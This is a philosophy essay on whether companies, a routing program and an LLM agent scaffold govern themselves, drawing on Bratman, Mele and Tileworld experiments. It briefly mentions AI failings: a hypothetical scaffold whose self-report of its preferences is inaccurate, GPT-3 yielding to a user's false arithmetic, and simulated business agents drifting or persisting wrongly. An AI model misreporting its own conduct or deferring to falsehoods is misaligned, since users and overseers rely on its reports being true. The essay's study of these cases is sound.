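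The owner could test this using Plunkett and colleagues' method. She would give the scaffold fifty choices between plain and impressive versions of the same letter, estimate from its choices how much weight it gives to sounding impressive, and compare that with the weight it reports. A thin scaffold would repeat the line in its file that sounding impressive counts for nothing, but keep choosing the more impressive letter. A more capable one would report that it still leans towards impressive letters. The requirement would exclude the first scaffold and admit the second without appealing to experience.

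It would also admit the van program. If a programmer adds a command that prints the table of weights, the printout will exactly match the weights the program uses and will change whenever the table does. By this measure, the program would count as knowing its own weights better than any person. Singh and colleagues make a similar point with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal quantity passes a threshold. The right state would cause the rule's reports, and they could be accurate, but the rule wouldn't be monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

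The defender can exclude the program only by requiring that an agent use its self-model to correct itself across a wide range of conduct. This requirement mostly repeats the earlier demand for breadth, which a larger program could meet.

| Requirement | Ferry company | Van program | Agent scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans that refer to one another | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
| A policy that supports itself | Meets it if the board adopts one | Fails, but one more line would fix that | Meets it if a line in its file has that effect |
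| The end of governing itself over time | Meets it if it values independence for its own sake | Fails, unless a bonus and a prediction are enough | Unclear; writing the end in a file isn't enough |
| Thinking of itself as itself, policies included | Meets it if its records track its own breaches | Fails; it has only a flag for its disk | Meets it if it notices and corrects its own breaches |
| A causally grounded self-model | Meets it if its reports come from its actual decisions | Meets it once it can print its table | Depends on the model |

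People would fail a strict version of the last requirement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes classic experiments in which people confidently gave reasons that had demonstrably not caused their choices. Ruth may likewise be wrong about why she gave the flour merchant an honest answer. If her policy led her to give it, she governed herself, even if she attributes the answer to good manners. Similarly, the two Qwen3 copies made much the same choices, and it is hard to believe that the later one acquired a standpoint just by becoming able to describe its weights.

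A self-model is more useful when an agent's conduct differs from its policy. Once the scaffold recognises that it still prefers grand letters, it can either change how it writes or delete the rule from its file. An accurate description of its weights isn't enough to determine which it should do.

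## Whether norms for reconsidering plans exclude the doubtful cases

When the scaffold has to choose between following its rule and deleting it, it must decide whether to reconsider something that an earlier policy had settled. Planners can reconsider too often or too rarely. If Ruth reconsidered her choice of premises whenever she passed an empty shop, she would never get as far as ordering an oven, but if she never reconsidered it, she would sign the lease even after learning that the landlord meant to knock the building down. Bratman counts stability over time among the norms on plans, so a defender can ask whether the doubtful cases handle reconsideration as a self-governing agent should.

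### When it pays to think again

Thinking takes time and effort, so a simple rule is to reopen a settled question when

p × G > C.

Here p is the chance that thinking again will produce a better plan, G is the average gain if it does, and C is the cost of the thinking. G has to allow for the cost of changing course. If Ruth moves to another shop, she must pay off the electrician she booked for the first one, and that comes out of G. With invented figures, the rule works like this:

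| Situation | p | G | p × G | C | Reopen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth has chosen a shop, and another one comes up for rent | 10% | £2,000 | £200 | £300 | No |
| She hears that the council will dig up her street in October | 60% | £2,000 | £1,200 | £300 | Yes |
| The vans are out and the roads are clear | 2% | 30 points | 0.6 points | 1 point | No |
| A bridge on the route closes | 90% | 30 points | 27 points | 1 point | Yes |

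The van program can follow the rule at least as well as Ruth can, and it could take its figures from its own records. If replanning on 1,000 quiet mornings improved the routes on 20 of them, by an average of 30 points, then p is 2 per cent and G is 30.

Ruth can't estimate p and G for every shop she passes, because that would take nearly as much thought as reconsidering. Software designers face the same difficulty. Bratman worked on it in 1988 with David Israel and the computer scientist Martha Pollack. Pollack explains in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* that their program would screen out options that conflict with its plans, unless an option looked important enough at first sight to trigger an override. *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* argues that detailed proposals for such a trigger have either suited only one task or needed too much computing. It proposes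 that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect that takes almost no effort to assess. For example, a shop at half the rent would prompt Ruth to reconsider, because she can easily read the figure in the window.

### Resolutions

The rule gives bad results when the agent's estimate of the gain is wrong. Once Ruth is at the party, a second glass of wine seems worth far more to her than it did when she resolved to stop at one, so she expects a large gain from reconsidering.

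The philosopher Richard Holton's account of resolutions fits such cases. According to a review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he takes a resolution to be a pair of intentions, one to do something at a certain time and the other not to abandon the first in the face of expected temptations. *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* explores the view that weakness of will is failure to persist in one's resolutions, which differs from acting against one's judgement of what is best.

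Holton doesn't think Ruth should act against her judgement at the party. Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, report that he advises her not to reconsider because she knows that reconsidering would change her mind, and that sticking to the resolution would then be irrational. His advice still allows her to reconsider when the resolution loses its point. If a friend tells Ruth that the bakery has no power and she can sleep until nine, she has learned something she hadn't resolved to ignore.

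*Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that the second intention is as open to temptation as the first. If the wine can weaken Ruth's intention to stop at one glass, it can also weaken her intention not to reconsider. This is less of a problem for a program. Suppose faulty traffic sensors make every side street look empty between five and six, so the programmers stop the van program from replanning during that hour. The restriction holds every time because nothing in the program works against it, which makes it more like Ulysses's rope than Ruth's resolve.

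### Bold and cautious agents

In *Introducing the Tileworld*, the computer scientists Pollack and Ringuette (1990) compared policies for reconsidering plans in experiments with a simulated robot. The robot moves about a grid and earns points by taking tiles to holes, while tiles, holes and obstacles appear and disappear unpredictably. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy for managing the robot's reasoning to depend largely on what its world was like.

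In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared "bold" agents, which finished their current plan before reconsidering, with "cautious" ones, which reconsidered at every opportunity. They used a simplified Tileworld, where agents score points by reaching holes that appear and disappear. They varied how fast the world changed and measured the share of the available score each agent collected. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, since cautious ones wasted time rethinking plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when it changed quickly, because they noticed sooner that a hole had vanished or that a nearer one had opened.

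Pollack later repeated the work in a more complicated Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel and earned extra points for matching a tile's shape to its hole. She tested fourteen degrees of commitment at eleven rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 clock ticks for each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing a plan, while the least committed stopped to weigh every change it noticed. The most committed agent had the higher average score at every rate of change, and the difference was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest.

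The bold agent's advantage grew with the rate of change, reached a peak and then shrank. In a slow world there was usually time to think. As change became faster, thinking did more harm, but so did missing an opportunity, and in the fastest world both agents failed at nearly everything. Pollack found no rate at which the cautious agent won, whereas Kinny and Georgeff did, so the value of boldness seems to depend on details of the agent as well as its world. Van Zee and Icard have since written Tileworld software in which the agent reasons about whether further reasoning is worthwhile.

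Hardly anyone would say that a program for moving tiles governs itself, even if it reconsiders its plans at a rate that suits its environment well. To exclude such programs using norms for reconsideration, a defender of functional criteria must require more than behaviour that conforms to those norms.

### Being guided by a norm

Suppose a cheaper shop comes up for rent while Ruth is in bed with flu. Under the norm she shouldn't reconsider her choice, and she doesn't, but only because she never hears about the shop. So she conforms to the norm without being guided by it.

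Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that conforming to a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for being accountable to it. A driver who speeds is still accountable to the speed limit, while a car too slow to exceed it always conforms without being accountable. Fleig-Goldstein takes from the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami the idea that commitment requires a readiness to criticise oneself, or accept criticism, when one falls short, and to try to do better.

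O'Brien, in *The Subjective Authority of Intention*, argues that intention itself involves a similar readiness. She compares two women, Concerned and Unconcerned, who fail in the same ways. Each promises the same evening to a friend and a sister, learns in December that she should have made her Christmas cake in November, and watches old comedies instead of reading *War and Peace*. Concerned chides herself, sets about cancelling one of the two arrangements, and later cancels her streaming subscriptions. Unconcerned feels no inclination to criticise herself and changes nothing. O'Brien doubts that Unconcerned ever intended to do these things.

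Concerned's reaction needn't come from simply caring more about cake. If she learns that the cake would have turned out badly and nobody would have eaten it, she may think that she was lucky not to have made it, and still think that she didn't act quite as she should have. O'Brien concludes that to intend something is to hold oneself to a standard. If the intender could have done it and hasn't found good reason to change her mind, she regards herself as having failed as an agent if she doesn't do it, and also as failing if she doesn't at least consider how to make up for it.

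O'Brien wants to explain, from the agent's own point of view, the hold that intentions have on us, and she assumes that they exert it through conscious thought. But the attitude she describes is a disposition, and shyness or defensiveness can hide it. We can describe much of the difference between Concerned and Unconcerned by what each would do after a failure, without mentioning how either would feel. The attitude also requires one to think of oneself, in a limited way, as the one who makes the plan and carries it out. This is a weaker form of the self-reference that the defender has already considered.

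But the attitude accompanies bad intentions as well as good ones. O'Brien describes someone who goes to the pub at lunchtime although she thinks she shouldn't, and on the way thinks she *must* stop for cash. Ruth could likewise reproach herself for forgetting to post her second lie. So if O'Brien is right, nothing can have intentions without this attitude, but having it doesn't guarantee self-government.

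The van program deducts five points for a late parcel whether a tyre burst or the program left out a step, so it does not distinguish bad luck from its own failure. A programmer could add a routine that does, and that allows ten more minutes for loading after an avoidable delay. The program would then make amends as Concerned does, but only in one small matter.

The ferry company can assess and correct its planning across much of its business. When a route opens late, it can distinguish the months lost to a storm from those its managers wasted, accept the regulator's criticism, and change how it plans the next route. Björnsson and Hess would attribute these responses to the company itself, much as they attribute guilt to corporations. Someone who doubts that corporations have attitudes would attribute them to the managers.

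The scaffold can easily produce apologies, but Fleig-Goldstein observes that language models often use "You're right", praise for a good point and an apology interchangeably. If the scaffold fails to back up the accounts, putting the next backup before the next deletion without being told to would be a better sign of the attitude O'Brien describes than an apology.

### Testing commitment by changing the limits

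Fleig-Goldstein wants a test for commitments that doesn't require us to establish what a system believes or whether it is conscious. He starts from the system's constraints, such as memory, time and information. A system is *resource-rational* if its strategy serves a goal at least as well as any other strategy available to something with the same constraints. It has a *meta-reflective capacity* towards that goal if it remains resource-rational when someone changes the constraints. A rule of thumb may suit a chess program that looks five moves ahead, but not one that looks fifty moves ahead. A program with the capacity would change its approach when it became able to look further ahead.

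The test applies to the reconsideration rule. Suppose the programmers move the van program to a computer ten times as fast, so that replanning loses 0.1 points instead of 1. The expected gain from replanning on a quiet morning is still 0.6 points, so the program should now replan. It will if it times its own planning and updates the figure for the loss, but not if that figure is fixed at 1 point in its code.

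One more routine gives the van program a little of the capacity by this measure. Fleig-Goldstein would accept that, since he says a smart toaster would be committed to toasting bread if it could still make toast when unplugged, fetch bread and order more online. He calls such commitments weak, and denies that having one makes a system a responsible agent. One system's commitment is stronger than another's if every constraint that defeats the first also defeats the second, but not the reverse. The van program might cope with a faster computer but not with a smaller memory or a false map, while the ferry company might cope with losing half its office staff, a harbour and its chairman.

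The test can also distinguish a broken commitment from a commitment with an exception. Fleig-Goldstein imagines two vegans who would both eat meat if starving on an island. One thinks this would be wrong but couldn't resist, and the other thinks veganism doesn't apply there. Training in self-control might stop the first from eating meat, but not the second. Similarly, suppose two ferry companies both sail ships with defects when nearly bankrupt. If teaching the managers to resist pressure keeps one company's ships in port, its rule against sailing with defects probably had no exception for bankruptcy.

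The unwilling addict is a problem for anyone who uses the test to identify an agent's standpoint. When his dealer disappears he finds another, and when his money runs out he sells his bicycle. He adapts to new obstacles better than most people pursuing a goal they believe in, though he would rather not take the drug at all. Hinchman uses such an addict to argue that an agent can have stable intentions even when his actions aren't fully attributable to him. Fleig-Goldstein can count the addict as committed, because he holds that a system can have a normative commitment to any end, but commitment in this sense isn't a standpoint.

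He also says that observing the capacity *entails* a commitment, and is not just evidence of one. That follows only if the capacity is sufficient for commitment, which a critic of functional conditions would deny. The test is more convincing as a necessary condition, since he argues that nothing can govern itself by norms without being committed to any.

### How language-model agents reconsider

Fleig-Goldstein thinks that language models already have limited commitments to rational norms. GPT-3 would agree that 3 + 3 = 7 if a user insisted, while GPT-4 kept to 6. But image generators asked for a room without an elephant would draw one, apologise, and then draw another. Newer models do better at this but have similar faults. He also cites work showing that models put less effort into a task when it is part of a larger one, and lose track of information in the middle of a long text.

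Such faults could make the scaffold abandon a plan without reconsidering it. Engineers call a gradual departure from an assigned goal "goal drift". Ruth would drift if she never gave up her plan to open a bakery but by August was spending all her time on its logo. An agent that drifts has not judged that a better plan is worth the effort of thinking, because it has not reconsidered its plan.

The simulated businesses of 2025 and 2026 provide examples of needless persistence. The agent that gave up on its online shop was idle for most of its remaining turns. It had no other use for those turns, so even a small chance of recovery would have justified reconsidering. The vending agent that declared its business closed held to that conclusion even though the daily fee continued, which was a clear sign that it was wrong.

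Reconsideration can also depend on the scaffold's notes. In the startup simulation, an agent that kept no record of exploitative clients had little reason to change its plan for dealing with them. An owner could test her scaffold by shortening its context to see whether it takes fuller notes, or by making each model call more expensive to see whether it replans less often. A scaffold that passed would be guided by more than a fixed timetable for replanning, but passing would show only that it pursues its plan intelligently.

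### Regret at the end of a plan

Bratman uses later regret to explain why self-governance over time supports keeping Ruth's resolution about the wine but not an intention to drink Kavka's toxin. Kavka thinks you couldn't even form that intention, because you know you would have no reason to drink once the money was yours. You could easily form it if you were paid for drinking rather than for deciding to drink.

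According to Hinchman, someone facing temptation expects to regret abandoning her intention, while someone in the toxin puzzle expects to regret carrying it out. This regret comes at what Bratman calls "plan's end", when the agent looks back on what she did. Bratman judges the earlier decision by what the agent believed when she made it, so a guest who kept to one glass and then missed the last bus does not have the relevant kind of regret.

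Regret can be understood functionally here. Suppose you took a pill that removed all unpleasant feelings of regret. Those feelings would no longer count against drinking the toxin, but if you drank it, you would still conclude afterwards that you had made yourself ill for nothing. Bratman's contrast depends on that later assessment and its effect on what you can intend now. An agent could make such an assessment without any unpleasant feeling, as the van program does in a small way when it forecasts how tomorrow's scoring will rate today's choice.

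Hinchman raises a problem that is hard to solve with such a forecast. Suppose you are about to join a cult that will make you hate your parents, and you plan to spend a last week showing them that you love them. You expect to regret that week for the rest of your life, but this doesn't stop you from intending it, and it shouldn't. Hinchman concludes that the end of a plan is a point of view that you *project* from your present way of making sense of things, which may differ from the one you expect to have. The regret that matters is regret at having trusted your earlier intention, which he expresses as "What on earth was I thinking?"

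The van program would go wrong here if its programmers were about to replace its table with one that rewarded breakages, because its forecast would use the new table. The programmers could make it use whichever weights last longest. That would give the right answer for Ruth, whose enthusiasm for wine passes by morning, but the wrong one for the cult member, whose hatred will last. The ferry company might face the same problem before a takeover by owners who despise its safety rule, and so might the scaffold before its user installs a new language model.

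To decide which later assessments count, an agent must already have some view of which changes would develop its standpoint and which would replace it. Anticipated regret can help a standpoint guide action over time, but it can't give an agent a standpoint. The ferry company's board might have a view about which changes would develop its standpoint, and act on it. A defender who says that the van program has no such view is relying on her earlier reasons for denying that it has a standpoint.

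### Doubts about self-governance over time

Nefsky and Tenenbaum deny that acting on an earlier decision raises any special problem about autonomy. Suppose you decide at breakfast to have a burrito for lunch, and at noon you order one. Some philosophers worry that your earlier self is then telling you what to do, and conclude that decisions must create reasons or rational requirements to follow through. Nefsky and Tenenbaum reply that you made the decision, so you are doing what you yourself decided. The worry treats your earlier self as someone else, which is incompatible with the idea that you were deciding for yourself in advance.

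They also reject Bratman's claim that shuffling reduces self-governance. Suppose you think a red shirt and a blue shirt are equally good, and you tell the salesman red, then blue, then red again. You are indecisive, but a single point of view guides you throughout, that either shirt will do. They think the same is true if you go to lunch between changes of mind. On this view, Sartre's young man can govern himself fully while shuffling between his mother and the Free French.

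They also object to the analogy with shared agency. Ruth may need only one intention that lasts from January to March, not two that interlock. Even if the analogy holds, she is still one agent, so a standpoint that supports two options equally doesn't break down when she switches between them. Tenenbaum (2021), in *On self-governance over time*, grants that self-governance may support norms on plans at a single moment, but doubts that any notion of self-governance over time can support norms of stability.

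Bratman can answer that a life of constant shuffling lacks something we value, even if each choice is the agent's own. The young man who changes his mind every week will neither look after his mother nor fight. This shows that shuffling can make him ineffective, but an ineffective person may still direct what he does. The Tileworld experiments also measured effectiveness.

If Nefsky and Tenenbaum are right, the defender can't exclude the scaffold just because it switches back and forth between two equally good accounting programs. They also make autonomy easier to achieve, because they hold that you act autonomously if you intended to do something and did it because of that intention. They allow that other conditions may apply, and anyone who grants that the van program has intentions would need those conditions to deny that it acts autonomously.

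Their answer depends on the same agent existing at both times. They can leave open what makes Ruth the same person in January and March, because every serious theory will count her as one person. But if the scaffold's user replaces its language model on 15 June, it is no longer obvious that the agent finishing the work is the one that decided how to do it, even if the new model follows the old plan exactly.

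## Whether it matters who wrote the policies

A user who replaces the scaffold's language model may also change what the scaffold treats as important, without giving the scaffold any say. A defender might argue that other people set the priorities in all three doubtful cases from the start. Founders wrote the ferry company's charter, programmers set the van program's points, and a developer wrote the scaffold's instructions. On this argument, other people govern these systems, however faithfully the systems follow their policies.

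### A change of values overnight

The philosopher Alfred Mele described a person in this position in his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*. *Group Responsibility and Historicism* (Collins and de Haan 2023) quotes a later version of the case. Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he secretly hires psychologists to work out how Ann ranks her values. He then has brainwashers give Beth the same ranking and erase everything that competes with it.

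When Beth sits down to write the next morning, she meets every condition that Ann meets at that moment. Her policies about what counts fit together and guide her work, and she would endorse them if asked. Yet it is natural to say that Ann governs herself and Beth doesn't, because the dean chose Beth's priorities.

The planning theory has a partial answer, because it explains Ruth's self-governance partly by links between her intentions at different times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism*, Bratman can therefore say that manipulators violate a person's agency when they break the links between her present attitudes and her past. If Beth had planned to spend the summer sailing, that plan no longer guides what she does. But by the summer she will have made new plans and carried many of them out, all according to the dean's priorities. The encyclopedia adds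 that a manipulator could program someone's whole life in advance, including these links.

Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, restates the condition he draws from such cases. Slightly simplified, a person does not act freely, and is not morally responsible for her action, if all of the following are true:

1. For years, her values kept her from even wanting to do such a thing.
2. She was morally responsible for having those values.
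3. Manipulators recently and suddenly transformed her values, without her consent and through no fault of hers, so that the action became attractive.
4. As a result, either she can't bring herself to do otherwise, or she could do so only because of implanted values that are radically unlike her old ones.

This condition rules out only a certain kind of past, so an agent with no past at all can meet it. Mele sets the condition this way to allow for Athena, an imaginary being who comes into existence by magic with beliefs, desires and values already in place, and who can shed any of these values at will. If such a being is possible, Mele sees nothing to prevent her from holding her values autonomously from the first moment.

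Mele's condition therefore doesn't exclude the doubtful cases. The ferry company had no values before its founders wrote the charter, so the charter didn't replace any. The same is true of the van program's table and the scaffold's first instructions.

### Bratman and the neurosurgeon

Bratman discussed manipulation in a 2000 comment on a book by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if it results from a way of deciding that she has made her own. She makes it her own by coming to see herself as someone whose choices have effects and whom others may fairly resent or thank for them.

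In reply, Bratman imagined that a neurosurgeon secretly operates on his brain. She gives him new desires, including desires about which desires should move him, and they all favour one course of action. They are also strongly responsive to reasons for and against that course. The surgeon has behaved badly, but Bratman held that she may still have created a responsible agent.

He suspected that our reactions to the case depend on what we think reasons are. If all the patient's reasons come from whatever ends he happens to have, then the surgeon changed what he has reason to do when she changed his ends, and his skill in responding to reasons only makes him better at serving the ends she gave him. But if some reasons hold whatever his ends are, responding to them could lead him to reject the ends she implanted.

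Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, answer that it also matters how someone came to respond to real reasons. They describe Mary, a firm supporter of abortion rights until a surgeon secretly makes her an opponent. Mary would change her mind if she recognised a good reason to, but they think her choices are not yet her own. Her choices could soon become her own, for example if she found out about the surgery and accepted the result.

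Fischer and Ravizza also disagree with Bratman about Judith, a peaceful woman in whom scientists implant a strong but resistible desire to attack a friend. Bratman considers her culpable if she gives in, which they find too severe. Talbert takes a view close to Bratman's in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (2009). In a version of Mele's case where Beth wakes up with the values of the murderer Charles Manson, Talbert thinks we could reasonably blame her for injuring someone. She treats her own desires as more important than her victim's well-being, and we can be right about that without knowing how she came to do so.

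This dispute concerns blame, and people can be to blame for acts in which they don't govern themselves, such as Ruth's second lie. Judith's case is easy for the planning theory because she has acquired an urge but no policy in favour of violence. She fails to govern herself when she gives in to the urge, whoever put it there. Beth's case is harder because her policies are themselves implanted. A planning theorist who ignores the past must say Beth governs herself once she has enough new plans, and perhaps from the first morning. Bratman's remarks about the neurosurgeon suggest he could accept this.

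### Stronger historical conditions

Collins and de Haan set out two other principles that might exclude more of the doubtful cases. Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers accept an agent's first set of values, wherever it came from, as long as it doesn't prevent her from being responsible later. Any later changes must come through her own deliberation. Michael McKenna's principle concerns values that an agent can't shed at will. If such values help produce her action, she is directly responsible for it only if she had the opportunity to assess, endorse and sustain them.

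None of these philosophers designed his principle for the three cases, but applying the principles gives roughly these results:

| Principle | Ferry company | Van program | Agent scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mele | Not excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| Haji and Cuypers | Not excluded if its charter lets it develop into a responsible agent | Excluded; it has no way to develop into one | Unclear |
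| McKenna | Not excluded by its safety rule, which six directors can change; excluded at first by any founding purpose it can't yet change | Excluded; it can't change its points and never had a chance to assess them | Not excluded by the rule in its file; excluded by any trained tendency that it can't drop and never had a chance to assess |

Something like what happened to Beth can also happen to a company. Collins and de Haan describe an organisation that puts its workers' safety first for years, until an outside administrator takes control. He makes its committee use a premise-based procedure, like the one that kept the ferry company's decisions consistent. The committee votes separately on reducing safety engineers' hours, delaying maintenance and raising output. Each member opposes one of these measures, but each measure wins a majority, and together they lead to an accident that kills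 several workers.

In another of Collins and de Haan's examples, a clothing company exists to treat its workers fairly. Its owners sell shares to the public without consulting the company, and its new duty to maximise profit leads it to use sweatshop labour. Collins and de Haan think that all three principles excuse both organisations but that both are still responsible, and they propose revising the principles.

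Their judgement is plausible but doesn't show that either organisation governs itself. The first could have asked what the three measures would do together, so it may be to blame for *failing* to govern itself. The second is acting against the purpose it has always had, and if we hesitate to say that Beth governs herself, we should hesitate here too.

### Puppets and their springs

Some critics think that companies are always in Beth's position. In *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)*, Hess discusses the objection that companies are puppets of outside forces. Haji had raised a version of this worry in 2006, asking whether collectives have their own "actional springs", the states from which an agent's actions flow. He concluded that collectives probably couldn't meet his standards for responsibility.

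Hess replies that a company's own commitments are its actional springs, and that the company has its own way of responding to reasons. For example, if the ferry company's departments stop an oil leak piecemeal, the company has corrected its conduct through its own commitments, without an outside order.

She doesn't treat every change inside a company as the company's own doing. She would compare imposing a belief on it, in violation of its existing commitments, to brainwashing or hypnosis. She thinks this is very unusual, even when a new chief executive arrives, because executives make changes gradually and have to negotiate with the commitments and structures they find.

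This answers the puppet objection only as it applies to where the company's conduct comes from *now*. But the van program also acts from an internal table that nobody touches during the day. To show that the sources of the company's conduct are its own, Hess has to rely on the company's ability to correct itself as well as on those sources being internal.

### Nobody chooses an upbringing

People don't write their first policies either. Ruth's parents taught her to pay her debts, and she had no more say in that than the ferry company had in its charter. If this origin doesn't stop her from governing herself, it is unclear why a similar origin should stop a company or a program.

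The philosopher Derk Pereboom makes a related argument using four cases in which a man commits a murder. In the first, manipulators control his brain from moment to moment. In the second, they program him at the start of his life and then leave him alone. In the third, his community indoctrinates him as a child. In the fourth, he has an ordinary upbringing in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, and concludes that the man is not responsible in any of them. A defender of the ferry company can start from the ordinary case instead and argue that if Ruth governs herself after an ordinary upbringing, then having one's values set by others is compatible with self-governance.

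Mele accepts part of this. If children ever become responsible for what they do, they must be responsible for some actions without being responsible for anything in themselves that led to those actions. So responsibility for an action can't require responsibility for its sources. McKenna says the values two such children start with are "just dumb luck".

But Mele thinks origins sometimes matter. He describes Mickey, a kind little boy. Manipulators give Mickey a rascal's values overnight, and the next day he is cruel to a playmate. It seems unfair to blame him, even though he wasn't yet responsible for his earlier kindness. Part of Mele's explanation is that Mickey had already learned from the consequences of his behaviour and adjusted it, so he had some control over the values that the manipulators erased.

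This explanation requires that Mickey already had values for the manipulators to overwrite. Parents bringing up a child help her become someone who can have a standpoint, rather than overruling one she already has. The same is true of founders and programmers. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that a designer's choice of a machine's beliefs and desires resembles covert manipulation, and so excuses the machine from responsibility. But the dean interfered with someone who already had priorities, and no such agent exists when the designer makes that choice.

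Courtenage makes an exception for companies, because they choose through their human members. He also allows that a very general design might leave a machine enough freedom to be responsible. The scaffold comes closer to this than the van program does, because its developer left most decisions about office work open. But a design can leave many decisions open without giving the machine any standpoint from which to make them.

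### Time, rejection and final ends

Gradual change matters for Ruth because it gives her time to object, which the van program couldn't do however much time it had. The defender might say that Ruth acquired her values gradually, while the van program got its table in an afternoon. But a programmer could raise the penalty for late parcels by one point a year for five years, and developers train a language model through a very long series of small adjustments.

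So perhaps what matters is having had a chance to reject what others instilled. Haji gives the example of a child whose parents beat sweetness into her, without encouraging any understanding that would let her question it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly reports the intuition that someone whose indoctrination left her unable to question her attitudes would be governed by her "programmers". Ruth had that chance. Suppose her father taught her that every injury must be repaid. Her policy against revenge rejects that lesson, so it is hard to call the policy her father's.

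But a past chance to reconsider one's values is of little use to someone who can no longer reconsider anything. Athena never had such a chance, but she can shed her values now. The present ability to reconsider therefore seems to matter most, and the defender can describe that ability by what it does, without mentioning history. The ferry company has it to some extent, since six directors can change the safety rule, while the van program lacks it.

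A more demanding version would require the power to revise one's final ends, the things one pursues for their own sake. A programmer might try to give the van program this power by letting it change its own points. Random changes wouldn't express any view of the program's own. If it changed the points to reduce customer complaints, reducing complaints would be its final end, and it couldn't revise that.

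Ruth can't revise all her ends at once either. She can question her ambition because she values her friends, and question a friendship because she values honesty. So the defender should require only that an agent can revise some ends in light of others. This requirement excludes the van program even with its new routine. It would not exclude a much larger program that could revise its many ends in light of one another, but it is less obvious that such a program should be excluded.

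The ferry company can revise its ends, though slowly. Collins and de Haan point out that a company formed to make a profit from phones can't quickly become anything else, because of its contracts, investments and employees. The ferry company faces similar obstacles, but over ten years it could sell its ships and become a charity that runs lifeboats.

People can't always revise their final ends. The man who has spent twenty years looking after his brother may be unable even to want to stop. Strict coherentists think someone can act autonomously from a desire so central to her identity that she could not will to resist it. If the defender requires *every* final end to be open to revision, she has to deny that the man is autonomous.

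### Editing the file and being retrained

The scaffold can edit its own instruction file, which looks like a power to revise its ends. Suppose clients keep complaining about slow replies, and the scaffold changes its rule so that accuracy counts only one and a half times as much as speed. We can check whether this is a real revision with List's counterfactual test of causal control. The test requires that the scaffold would have kept the old rule without the complaints, and that the new rule makes its replies faster. If the scaffold edits the rule only because the user pasted in a prompt, the edit is much weaker evidence that it can revise its ends.

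If it is acceptable for others to supply an agent's first policies, it should also be acceptable for them to supply her ability to revise them. A critic may object that the scaffold's developer gave it permission to edit the file and chose the model that decided on the edit. But parents also tell their children to think for themselves, and no child chooses the temperament with which she does so.

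A bigger problem is that the scaffold can edit itself only by writing reminders, whereas the developer could retrain the model to remove its tendency toward grand letters. Ruth is often in the same position as the scaffold, since her policy didn't remove her desire for revenge.

Suppose the developer retrains the model overnight so that it puts pleasing the user above accuracy. This resembles what the dean did to Beth only if the scaffold already had a standpoint. If it had none, the retraining overruled nobody, just as resetting a thermostat overrules nobody. So we can't show that the scaffold has autonomy by claiming that retraining violates it.

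We learn even less from the mere possibility of retraining. The dean could have had Ann brainwashed too, but she governed herself as long as he didn't. An agent that others can alter at will does lack independence from other people's domination, which is one of several ideas called autonomy that Knutzen (2020) separates in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*. A slave lacks this independence, as do the scaffold and a company whose owner can overrule its board. But a slave may have a standpoint as clear as anyone's and act on it whenever her master lets her, so this independence is different from self-governance.

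### Responding to real reasons

Knutzen thinks theories of autonomy pay too much attention to whether an agent's attitudes are truly her own. He treats that as secondary and holds that autonomy is mainly the ability to recognise and pursue what really matters. On this view, the dean's interference would matter largely through its effect on Beth's ability to see what is worth doing.

*The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy* argues that rival theories have to explain why factual information should matter so much more to autonomy than evaluative information. If Ruth signs a lease because the landlord lied about the building, she has less control over her life than she thinks. Perhaps the same is true of someone who gives up all her friends because she can't see that friendship is worth anything.

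Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility suggests a way to measure responsiveness to reasons. An agent must recognise an intelligible pattern of reasons and be able to act on them, though she needn't act on every good one. In the encyclopedia's example, Matilda is enjoying a waltz. If she would stop for $1,000, she should normally be willing to stop for $1,001. Some language models failed a test much like this one when Ajayi and colleagues offered them improved versions of an outcome.

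The van program fails much more badly. It responds to lateness, breakage and fuel, but if a driver reports that someone has collapsed in the road, nothing in the table gives it a reason to send help. The ferry company can pass if an inquiry could lead it to see that £5 million is too low a figure for a serious injury. A company whose procedures took account only of costs would fail. The scaffold can recognise reasons that nobody listed, such as that an invoice is part of a scheme to cheat a pensioner. Its owner could test whether it acts on such reasons reliably enough.

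The requirement does not make the answer depend on consciousness. Mogensen's Artemis would meet it, although she has no emotions. It doesn't include the further claim that only a being that has felt pain can understand why pain matters. But the requirement isn't purely functional either. To apply it, we have to know which considerations really are reasons, and we can't learn that from a description of what an agent's states do.

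It also risks excluding people whose values are coherent but badly mistaken. Knutzen can reply that they need only the *capacity* to see what matters, which they may have without using it. He also argues that his view needn't conflict with liberal politics. But if a fanatic has lost that capacity and her policies still direct her life, his view implies that she is not autonomous. Bratman's theory doesn't support that conclusion.

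### Borrowed meaning

Another argument that a system's policies are someone else's is that their meaning comes from someone else. Keshet (2026) makes this argument about language models in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. We can learn the temperature from a thermometer that reads 22°C, but the reading means nothing to the thermometer, and if it is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet calls this derived intentionality, where "intentionality" is the property of being about something. When a person sees a dog and thinks there is one in the yard, her thought has intrinsic intentionality because it means something to her.

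Keshet argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself, and that such an agent needs states with intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard its actions as its own. He thinks language models have neither. They learn statistical patterns in text, calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text, and usually pick one partly at random. He denies that this randomness amounts to choice.

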